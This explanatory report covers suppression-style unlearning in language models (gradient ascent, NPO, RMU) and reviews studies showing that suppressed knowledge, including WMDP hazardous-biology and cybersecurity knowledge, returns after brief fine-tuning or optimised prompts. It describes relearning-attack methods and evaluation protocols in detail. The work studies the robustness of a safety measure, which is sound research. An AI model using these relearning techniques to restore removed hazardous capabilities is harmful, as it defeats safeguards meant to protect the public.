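# Why suppression-style unlearning is quickly reversed by fine-tuning

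## How suppression-style unlearning works

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. European and Californian privacy laws let people demand the deletion of their personal data, publishers object when a large language model reproduces their books and articles, and safety researchers worry about models that could help somebody build a biological weapon. A developer could meet any of these demands by deleting the offending text and retraining from scratch, but doing this for every request is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers instead train the finished model a little further, with an objective that keeps the unwanted knowledge out of its outputs.

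After unlearning with these methods, a short period of further training, sometimes on unrelated text, often brings the knowledge back. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the knowledge stays in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and unlearning changes only how the model retrieves it. Another is that unlearning changes the weights too little, leaving them too close to the originals. A third is that unlearning changes the same parts of the model that any later training will change again.

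### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole passage, p, is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of p, averaged over the training text, so the loss falls as the model makes the text more likely. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Training changes the weights in many small steps down the gradient.

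Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves like the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires the output of the unlearning procedure to be statistically close to what the original training algorithm would have produced from the retain set.

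Under this standard, an unlearned model should answer as if it had never seen the data. A model that was never trained on text about a certain author has still learned English and the usual form of a biography, so it will answer a question about the author's birthplace with a fluent sentence that names the wrong town. Gibberish and a blanket "I don't know" are both far from that behaviour. But the standard applies only to outputs. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines unlearning as minimising a distance between two distributions of outputs, and its formula has no term for the weights. Two models can therefore satisfy it equally well and have quite different internals.

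The retrained model is also the baseline for relearning, the recovery of unlearned knowledge through further fine-tuning. Any competent model will learn the forget set if trained on it, so recovery is evidence that some knowledge remained only when it is faster than in a model that never had the knowledge.

The retrained model seldom exists, so most studies, as Xu and colleagues note, use empirical proxies. The benchmark TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids this problem by using 200 invented authors, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs. A fine-tuned model must forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of these authors. Because the authors appear in no model's pretraining data, researchers can produce a true reference with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining ones. TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the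 unlearned model with this reference. Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then fails to distinguish the two models. This does not show that the models are the same, and the test compares only their outputs.

"Suppression-style unlearning" means training a model further so that it no longer shows some knowledge, without a guarantee that the knowledge has left the weights. Ren and colleagues classify methods by intention, putting gradient ascent and methods derived from it under removal and representation misdirection under suppression. They also discuss recent findings that many removal methods may in practice behave like suppression. This report counts all of these methods as suppression-style, whatever their designers intended, because none of them guarantees that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

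### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. For each token, the model passes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, through the layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The values the model computes internally while processing a text are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

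A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes a set of proportions over the earlier tokens, and adds a mixture of information from them in those proportions. In "The capital of France is", attention is what lets the vector at "is" pick up something from "France". The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), works on each position separately. It holds about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out, and they proposed the reading of it that unlearning research now relies on. Leaving out a constant term, the MLP computes

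    MLP(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + ... + m_n v_n,   where m_i = f(x · k_i)

Here x is the vector arriving from the residual stream. Each key k_i is a row of the MLP's first weight matrix, and each value vector v_i is a row of its second. The function f is a simple nonlinearity, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The coefficient m_i is an activation that measures how strongly the input matches the key, and the MLP adds v_i, scaled by m_i, to the residual stream.

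Geva and colleagues tested whether the keys correspond to recognizable patterns in text. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. Graduate students examined the 25 text fragments with the highest coefficients for each key and found at least one pattern for every key, such as fragments about television shows or fragments that end in a time range. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to surface features such as a shared last word, and keys in the upper layers to topics.

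The evidence on the value vectors is weaker. The researchers converted each one into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that followed the example that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In the upper layers the two agreed in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, which is far above the chance rate of 0.0004 per cent but still a small minority. In the lower layers agreement was close to zero. A typical input also activates between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's pairs, and in at least about 68 per cent of the examples the layer's leading prediction differed from that of every pair in it. The pairs should therefore not be thought of as each storing one fact. The key-value reading still holds as a description of the algebra, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same decomposition.

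A fact can therefore stop appearing in the model's output in two ways. Further training can change the value vectors, which changes the content the MLP contributes. It can also leave the value vectors unchanged and alter the coefficients, so that the MLP no longer adds the same content to the stream when it should. The coefficients depend on x as well as on the keys, so changing an early layer shifts the coefficients in all later layers without changing any weights there. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) separates the effects of unlearning into these two kinds.

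### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent (GA) is the oldest and crudest of the methods. It takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set F and flips the sign:

    L_GA = average over F of log p

Minimising this quantity makes the forget text less probable. The idea is that training used gradient descent on this text, so gradient ascent should approximately undo it. But the loss does not depend on the retrained model. It keeps falling at the same rate as log p falls, and log p has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues observe that ascent may move the model towards the retrained one at first, but will then move it past.

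In ordinary training, if q is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − q, which shrinks to 0 as q approaches 1. Gradient ascent has the same factor but drives q towards 0, so the gradient approaches its full size on tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their TOFU runs with 1 per cent of the authors to forget, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and deteriorated drastically afterwards. Under gradient ascent alone, the model's general performance fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Some people stop early to avoid this, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment to stop varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

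Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set R:

    L_GradDiff = L_GA + λ · L_retain,   where L_retain = − (average over R of log p)

The constant λ sets how much the retain set counts. The combined loss is lower when the model makes forget text improbable and keeps retain text probable. A common variant replaces L_retain with a penalty for differing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Either version protects the model's behavior only on text in the retain set or similar to it. The combined loss still has no lower bound, because a sufficiently low log p on the forget set can outweigh any finite loss on the retain set. In the same 1 per cent experiment, GA with a retain loss also peaked at the sixth step and then declined in the same way.

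### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a repair, borrows from the training that makes chatbots agreeable. In direct preference optimization a model sees pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred, and learns to raise the first relative to the second. NPO treats each forget text as a dispreferred answer and drops the preferred one. Write p_ref for the probability that the original model gave to the text, and b for a positive constant. Zhang and colleagues call b the inverse temperature; other papers just say temperature. The loss is then

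    L_NPO = (2/b) · average over F of log(1 + (p / p_ref)^b)

Unlike the GA loss, this loss cannot go below zero. It decreases as the ratio of the current probability to the original one falls, but each further halving of the ratio lowers the loss by less.

The gradient shows how quickly the returns diminish. Let r stand for p / p_ref. The derivative of log(1 + r^b) with respect to r is b · r^(b−1) / (1 + r^b). Since p_ref is a constant, the gradient of r with respect to the weights is r times the gradient of log p. Multiplying the two together with the leading 2/b gives, for a single forget text,

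    gradient of L_NPO = 2 r^b / (1 + r^b) · gradient of log p
                      = 2 p^b / (p^b + p_ref^b) · gradient of log p

The gradient of log p is the GA gradient, so NPO is gradient ascent with each text's gradient scaled by its own factor. At the start, p equals p_ref and the factor is 1, so the first step of NPO is a step of GA. The factor then falls as p falls. With a smaller b, the factor stays close to 1 for longer, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes GA in the limit as b approaches 0.

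If b = 1 and unlearning has brought p down to a tenth of p_ref, the factor is 2 × 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.18, so the push has lost more than four-fifths of its strength. By then the loss has covered about 86 per cent of the distance from its starting value to its floor. Yet the model is still near its start, because p is the probability of a whole passage. In a 100-token passage, p falls to a tenth when the average token's probability shrinks by only a little over 2 per cent. With b = 0.1, the same drop in p leaves the factor at 0.89, so how quickly the push fades depends heavily on b.

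The optimizer determines how much the fading factor shrinks each step. In plain gradient descent, the step shrinks in proportion to the factor. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. With AdamW, the factor probably works less directly, by giving more relative weight to the retain loss and to the forget texts whose probability has not dropped yet.

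In a simplified case, logistic regression with nearly orthogonal forget examples, the distance from the starting weights provably grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. In experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, the gap between the unlearned model's predictions and the original's on the forget set likewise grew rapidly under GA and levelled off under NPO. With 5 per cent of the authors to forget, only the NPO variants passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. With 10 per cent, only NPO combined with a retain loss passed it while largely preserving general performance. The retain loss even improved forgetting up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the form of the answers while the NPO term changed the facts in them.

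These results are good when judged only by the model's outputs. But the property that keeps NPO from severely damaging the model also keeps it close to the original model, which some researchers blame for fast relearning.

### Representation misdirection

The three losses above all act on the probability of text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's output and acts on its activations part of the way up the stack. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They chose a steering layer and drew a random vector u of length 1, which they then kept fixed. With h(t) for the activation at the steering layer on token t, and h_orig(t) for the original model's activation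 at the same place, the loss is

    L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²
    L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h_orig(t)‖²
    L_RMU    = L_forget + α · L_retain

The constant c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The first term trains the model to move its activations for every token of forget text to the same arbitrary point, whatever the token means. The second term trains it to keep its activations on harmless text unchanged.

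According to Li and colleagues, this causes forgetting because unusually large activations in the earlier layers are hard for the later layers to process. Later measurements fit that account. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that a larger c made accuracy on WMDP fall faster and further, but also significantly reduced general performance. It also found that with large c, the activations on forget text pointed almost exactly along u. Variants mostly change the target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the size of the original activation, and tests a version that adds random noise to the original activation instead of replacing it.

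RMU changes few weights. Li and colleagues computed the loss only at the steering layer and updated only the MLPs in that layer and the two below it. For Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, they steered at layer 7, so the changes fell in layers 5, 6 and 7. The RMU runs in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) also steered at layer 7 and trained layers 5 to 7. The layers above the steering layer keep their original weights, so any ability they lose after RMU is lost because their input has changed.

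On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0 to 28.2, where guessing gives 25. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1, but scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the unlearned material. Part of the reason may be the retain data. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain data, but found that RMU did better with general Wikipedia text, because retain data close to the forget set could restore the unwanted knowledge.

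Unlike TOFU's forget set, this one is a sample of a whole domain. Li and colleagues drew it from PubMed papers and GitHub documents, and deliberately left out the WMDP questions to test whether the unlearning would generalise. No one has a retrained reference model for this case, and building one would require first finding every relevant document in the pretraining data.

### How researchers score forgetting and relearning

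The simplest score is forget accuracy, the share of questions about the forget set that the model still answers correctly after unlearning. On four-option questions, a perfect result is 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. A ruined model also scores 25 per cent, so every serious evaluation adds a utility check such as MMLU. LLMU, one of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU, did poorly on both measures. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score only from 63.7 to 59.5, while MMLU fell to 44.7 and the rating for conversational ability fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the worst in the comparison.

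Extraction strength is a better measure of whether a model recites text than multiple-choice accuracy. The evaluator finds the shortest opening of a passage from which the model completes the rest word for word. The score is 1 minus the fraction of the passage in that opening, so a model that needs the first 20 tokens of a 100-token passage scores 0.8, and one that never completes it scores about 0. MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation), a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, tests for recitation, knowledge of the content, traces that reveal whether a text was in the training data, general utility, and behaviour under large or repeated removal requests.

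Relearning tests measure the model again after a limited round of further fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues compare the model before unlearning, after unlearning, and after relearning. They call forgetting reversible when relearning returns performance on the forget set almost to its original level, and catastrophic when unlearning has also damaged performance on the retain set. They relearn with as many examples as the forget set contains, drawn from the forget set itself, related retained data, or unrelated text. Recovery is fastest with the forget set. A relearning score is hard to interpret without the number and source of the examples, because with enough training even a model that never saw the forget set could learn it.

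When no retrained model exists, splitting the data can partly substitute for one. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, follow a protocol by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They divide the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, unlearn both, fine-tune the model on the larger part (80 per cent), and then test it on the smaller. The fine-tuning data contain almost none of the answers to the test questions, so a rise in accuracy on those questions suggests that the model had kept the answers. The main metric is the gain after relearning, defined as accuracy after fine-tuning minus accuracy just before it.

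Xiao and colleagues report that RMU cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6 per cent to 28.7, and that relearning raised it to 54.6. MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1 to 52.8 in the same run, a loss of about 12 points, whereas Li and colleagues reported a loss of one point on Zephyr-7B. The two studies used different models, retain data and settings, so RMU scores from one paper transfer only loosely to another.

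## How fast the knowledge returns, and whether it was still stored

Suppressed knowledge can return after very little training. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that models unlearned with RMU or LLMU regained about their original accuracy on the biology questions after further training on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. This usually took no more than 100 training steps. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a similar finding by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, in which an RMU model regained nearly all its accuracy on hazardous biology after fine-tuning on a handful of examples from outside the forget set.

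How quickly the knowledge returns does not by itself show where it came from. Fine-tuning may have brought out facts that the weights still held, but it may also have taught the model something new that raises its score, such as related facts or better test-taking habits. In that case, the higher score may not mean that the unlearning was reversed.

### Testing on facts that the fine-tuning cannot teach

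Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. An unlearning method has removed this fact if the weights it produces would look the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

    I(U(θ); Y) = 0

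where Y is the answer to the question, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Applying it directly would mean training the model again and again on altered versions of history, so Deeb and Roger estimate the quantity with an experiment.

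One test of whether unlearned knowledge is still stored, which Xiao and colleagues later borrowed, uses facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. The facts are split at random into a larger set T and a smaller set V. The model unlearns both sets, is fine-tuned on T alone, and is then tested on V. If the unlearning only hid the facts, training on T should undo the hiding, and the facts in V should reappear too because the same procedure hid them.

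Earlier relearning tests mostly counted the training steps or examples a model needed to recover the knowledge, and drew those examples from the forget set. Deeb and Roger object that such a count has no reliable baseline, and that the tester has to keep the training set small because a larger one may contain the answers. If the training facts are independent of the tested ones, the tester can train on hundreds of questions without revealing the answers.

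Three of Deeb and Roger's four datasets test knowledge from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into broad categories with little overlap, and a filtered version of WMDP. The filter removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, leaving only 785 of 3,260 questions. The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs randomly generated names with random birth years. The model could not have learned these pairings in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned it on them. In each dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

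Most of the runs used Llama-3-8B. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on wrong answers to the questions. Deeb and Roger unlearned on plain sentences but retrained and tested on multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should affect a fact no matter how someone asks about it. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5 per cent.

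RMU and gradient difference both cut accuracy on the forget set, and training on wrong answers cut it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V came back close to its original level with all three methods on all three pretraining datasets. Deeb and Roger summarise this as a recovery rate:

    recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T
                    / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

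The rate was above 88 per cent for pretraining knowledge. Because the original model goes through the same retraining, the ratio does not count gains that any model would make from practising on T as recovery. But it does not subtract the score expected from guessing, so it slightly overstates recovery. If the original model scored 80 per cent and the unlearned one 70.4, the rate would be 88 per cent, but the unlearned model would have regained 45.4 of the 55 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, or about 83 per cent. A model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed would still have a rate of 31 per cent.

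Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, but accuracy on the forget set was still high after retraining. They also ran the test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, they built a model that was certain to contain some. They trained only the first half of its layers on the random birthdays, until it answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Then they froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Unlearning lowered forget accuracy to 35 per cent and left retain accuracy at 82 per cent. The first half of the layers had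 not changed, so the information had to be there still, and retraining on T quickly brought forget accuracy back to 83 per cent.

Deeb and Roger expect that the test could still miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering the facts in T would then not uncover those in V. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that knowledge survived, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is gone.

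### Facts from fine-tuning behave differently

The result was different for birthdays that the model had learned in the ordinary way, without frozen layers. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35 per cent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is about the rate to expect from a model that had never seen them.

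An earlier version of the dataset accidentally contained a few names more than once, with different birthdays, and retraining with that version did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery for these two methods disappeared. The duplicates had made the facts slightly less independent, which was enough to reverse the conclusion.

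They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so facts added this way are easier to remove. They therefore warn that benchmarks that first teach the model invented facts may overestimate how well unlearning works on what the model learned in pretraining. TOFU is one such benchmark. The size of the effect is uncertain because they had only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

Later work supports the general idea that how a fact enters a model matters. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned several models on the same invented biographies and varied only the wording. When the facts to keep had only one wording, the facts to forget were harder to unlearn if the model had seen them in three paraphrases instead of one wording. Unlearning was also much harder when a passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Real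 facts usually occur in many wordings and in mixed passages, which suggests that they are harder to unlearn than a list of question-and-answer pairs. Wu and colleagues did not test this, because only the companies that train the large models can control what goes into pretraining. They also measured how hard the facts were to unlearn, not how quickly the models relearned them.

### Relearning from loosely related text

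Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested how loosely fine-tuning text can be related to the missing knowledge and still restore it. They fine-tuned unlearned models on text that was related to the test questions but did not contain the answers. In several experiments, they also used the same text to fine-tune a model that had never learned the answers.

One experiment trained Phi-1.5 on TOFU's invented authors and then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of them. The fine-tuning text mentioned only one book by each author, and the model was tested on the titles of the others. After 30 steps of relearning, it produced the missing titles in 40 per cent of cases. After 60 steps the figure had dropped to 20 per cent, apparently because the model began to overfit the new text. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU got 0 per cent after the same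 fine-tuning. Ten authors is a small sample, but titles such as "Le Petit Sultan" are hard to guess, and the untrained copy is the right control for testing whether the knowledge was still stored.

In a second experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat memorised passages from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned them. Fine-tuning it on general facts about the main characters led it to recite parts of the passages again, although GPT-4 had written the facts and they contained no sentence from the passages. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on the same facts left its Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with the original text, unchanged at 0.14.

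Hu and colleagues used an artificial task to control how closely the relearning text was tied to the target. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise long lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then had it unlearn lists of male names until it never produced the pair. The relearning text was the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". As the model became more likely to predict "Anthony", it also became more likely to predict "Mark", which the relearning text did not contain. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair every time if it had occurred seven times in each list, in 23 per cent of cases if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. Relearning on lists of female names recovered the pair in only 20 per cent of cases, and relearning on gibberish in only 9 per cent.

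The WMDP results look as strong but have a weaker control. Hu and colleagues put 70 questions to Zephyr-7B without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9. Unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO lowered the average to between 1 and 1.7, and fine-tuning on general public information about the subjects raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2. A language model had removed anything from that information that answered one of the questions. But the experiment did not include a version of Zephyr-7B that had never known the material, so it cannot show how much such a model would have gained from the same text.

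After gradient ascent, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 24.7 per cent without relearning, 25.1 after relearning on gibberish, 43.8 after relevant text in German and 47.8 after relevant text in English. So small, arbitrary changes to the weights are not enough to raise accuracy. But the comparison doesn't rule out that some of the gain came from repairing the model's damaged command of language, because gibberish could hardly do that.

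Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning on loosely related text restores unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to the form of the sentences, and only to a limited extent to their topic.

### The case that the knowledge is new

These measurements leave room for doubt about whether the unlearned model had kept the knowledge. Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence for that doubt. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it had no forgotten knowledge of the authors to recover, but its accuracy on the questions it had not trained on still improved significantly. Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, which let a model that trains on some of the questions do better on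 the others.

It is less clear what the model learned. The invented authors may resemble one another, the correct options may share a pattern, or a small model may simply have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. The exact explanation hardly matters to an evaluator, because any of these would look like relearning in an unlearned model.

They make the same point about prompts by roughly counting bits. Łucki and colleagues had optimised a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so such a string can carry roughly 1,500 bits. Giving the answers to 55 per cent of about 1,300 four-option questions takes roughly 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained them. The 1,500 bits are an upper limit, not evidence that the string did contain the answers,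 since the optimisation used fewer than ten questions. Fine-tuning changes far more numbers than optimising a prompt does, so the worry is stronger for fine-tuning.

Testing on facts that are independent of the retraining facts answers this objection, provided that somebody checks the independence. Deeb and Roger checked it for the random birthdays by giving the full retraining to a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score on V was 31.2 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. The control in Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment scored zero. That experiment used the same benchmark in which Feng and colleagues found leakage, but it asked the model to write a title that it was unlikely to guess, rather than choose from four options.

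This answer is incomplete, though, because Deeb and Roger ran the control only on the birthdays, where models unlearned with gradient difference or training on wrong answers recovered little. The high recovery rates for these two methods come from the three datasets without such a control. The two methods could therefore have removed the knowledge, as the birthdays, the cleanest dataset, suggest, while retraining on some facts in the other datasets helped the models infer the rest. I find this hard to believe of the historical dates, because I don't see how the year of one event would give away the year of another. It is more plausible for MMLU and WMDP, where broad knowledge helps with many questions. The objection doesn't apply to RMU, which had a high recovery rate on the birthdays too.

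### Repair, and answers that nobody could use

Gradient ascent can damage a model so badly that it produces gibberish and fails questions about everything, including the forget set. Further training on almost any sensible text may then restore its general ability. Part of the rise in WMDP accuracy would come from this general recovery, because a competent reader can answer some of the questions by ruling out implausible options, without knowing the hazardous fact.

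A small 2026 experiment shows both outcomes. A researcher took six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that different methods had unlearned on the WMDP biology material, and fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Maths problems cannot teach anybody virology. The original model scored 73.2 per cent on the biology questions. For the three methods that the report has already described, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

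| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, before maths training | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

The GradDiff model had also been guessing on MMLU, and it improved by about the same amount on both tests, so its gain in biology may only reflect repair of general damage. RMU and NPO gained in biology while their MMLU scores slipped slightly, and RMU's 41-point gain is very hard to explain as repair. The other three methods, which are variants or relatives of these, gained between 5 and 24 points in biology while their MMLU scores changed by at most about six points. Five of the six models therefore improved in biology without a comparable general gain.

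However, the overall MMLU score is too coarse a control to reveal damage close to the forget set, such as the losses in virology and computer security that RMU caused in Zephyr-7B. It would not reveal the repair of that damage either.

A further objection is that a model's multiple-choice score may rise without the model becoming able to give useful written answers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on WMDP biology and scored them in two ways. Accuracy tended to return to the original level when they scored the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gave the highest probability. It did not return in the same way when they scored the most probable answer text, and NPO models in particular stayed low. Hu and colleagues had already seen something similar with RMU. Relearning raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Zephyr-7B from 30.9 to 48.1 per cent, close to the original 51.8,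 but raised the grade for written answers only from 1.9 to 2.2, against an original 5.9. Most of the written answers repeated a single token.

The researcher behind the maths experiment also read the models' explanations of their answers. The main test recovered knowledge without training, by removing from the activations the direction in which the unlearned model differs most consistently from the original on forget text. Among the questions whose answers changed, only 40 per cent of the RMU model's explanations, and 47 per cent of those from a variant of RMU, supported the correct answer. The rest contradicted the chosen option or gave it no support. Even on questions that the models had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63 per cent of the explanations were sound, so some of the incoherence came from the unlearning itself. A smaller check after the maths training, in which the reader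 knew which model had written each explanation, found a similar pattern.

These results matter a great deal for judging whether a relearned model is dangerous, but less for deciding whether the knowledge was still stored. If a fact is independent of everything in the model's training data and the answer options give nothing away, the model cannot pick the right letter more often than chance unless it holds the fact. Above-chance accuracy on such facts is therefore evidence that the information is in the weights, even if the model can produce only the letter. Written answers can fail for other reasons, for instance because RMU's damage to the activations still disrupts text production. A recovered multiple-choice score on independent facts therefore supports the claim that knowledge survived, but not the claim that relearning gives a user the knowledge back.

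The evidence that knowledge survives unlearning is strongest for RMU. The facts it suppresses return after training on independent facts, web text or school maths, and the experiment with independent facts included a control. The evidence for gradient difference and NPO is good but depends more on the dataset and on how the evaluator scores the answers.

### What a sound relearning test must include

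The evaluator should test on facts that the fine-tuning data cannot teach, and check this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge. With invented facts this is simple, since any model trained before the dataset existed will do. The case of the duplicate names shows how easily an evaluator can be wrong without this check.

For knowledge from pretraining, the evaluator would ideally put the retrained model through the same fine-tuning, with the same data, number of steps and scoring. Researchers have made this comparison with image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. Evaluators of these models have to use a split into T and V instead, which shows whether the model kept facts, but not how many steps a model without them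 would have needed to learn them.

Evaluators need to measure general ability before and after relearning, both overall and in subjects close to the forget set. They should also put the original model through the same fine-tuning to see how much of the gain any model would have made. They need to report accuracy as points above chance, or above the score of a reference model if there is one, because a competent model without the hazardous knowledge may well beat guessing.

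The format of the questions needs to vary, because results in a single format may make unlearning look more or less robust than it is. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when its data share the format of the unlearning data, whereas Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference resisted retraining best when the unlearning, the retraining and the test all used multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage in a table for every combination of formats, including free writing, and declaring a limit on how much information an evaluation may put into the model.

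A failure to recover the knowledge is weak evidence that it was removed unless the evaluator tried hard to recover it. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its developers had trained to resist harmful fine-tuning, and it matched the accuracy of the fine-tuned original only when they searched widely over training settings. They also recommend always testing on pretraining knowledge, since a method that removes recently fine-tuned facts may only hide facts learned in pretraining.

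## The view that the knowledge stays and only its retrieval changes

On the usual account, a transformer recalls a fact in stages. MLPs in the early and middle layers add information about the subject of a question to the residual stream. Attention in later layers moves the relevant part to the position where the answer will appear, and the last layers turn it into scores for the next token. If unlearning changed only the final stage, the model would still look up the fact when asked but would not output it.

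In its strongest form, the view holds that suppression-style unlearning changes only how the model retrieves a fact. The weights that store the fact survive, and so do the upstream representations, which are the activations in the layers before the point where unlearning takes effect. Once fine-tuning reverses the few changes that hide some of the facts, the others return too, as they did in Deeb and Roger's test.

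### Putting pieces of the original model back

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 paper, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Yihuai Hong and colleagues made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget ten concepts each, then put back pieces of the original models to see which restored the old output. Each model knew its concepts well, such as Harry Potter and Star Wars for LLaMA, or eBay and diabetes for OLMo. For each concept, the researchers took 6,000 passages from OLMo's pretraining data or from a public replica of LLaMA's. They unlearned with GradDiff and with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO derives.

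Unlearning can act on the MLPs' value vectors, on the coefficients that scale them, or on the output of attention. The researchers restored each of these separately, in five consecutive layers at a time. To restore the value vectors, which are weights, they copied back the original weights. To restore the coefficients and attention outputs, which are activations, they used activation patching, which meant running the original model on the same text, recording these activations, and writing them into the unlearned model as it ran.

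They measured the result with a knowledge recovery score:

    KRS = 1 − (error of the restored model / error of the unlearned model)

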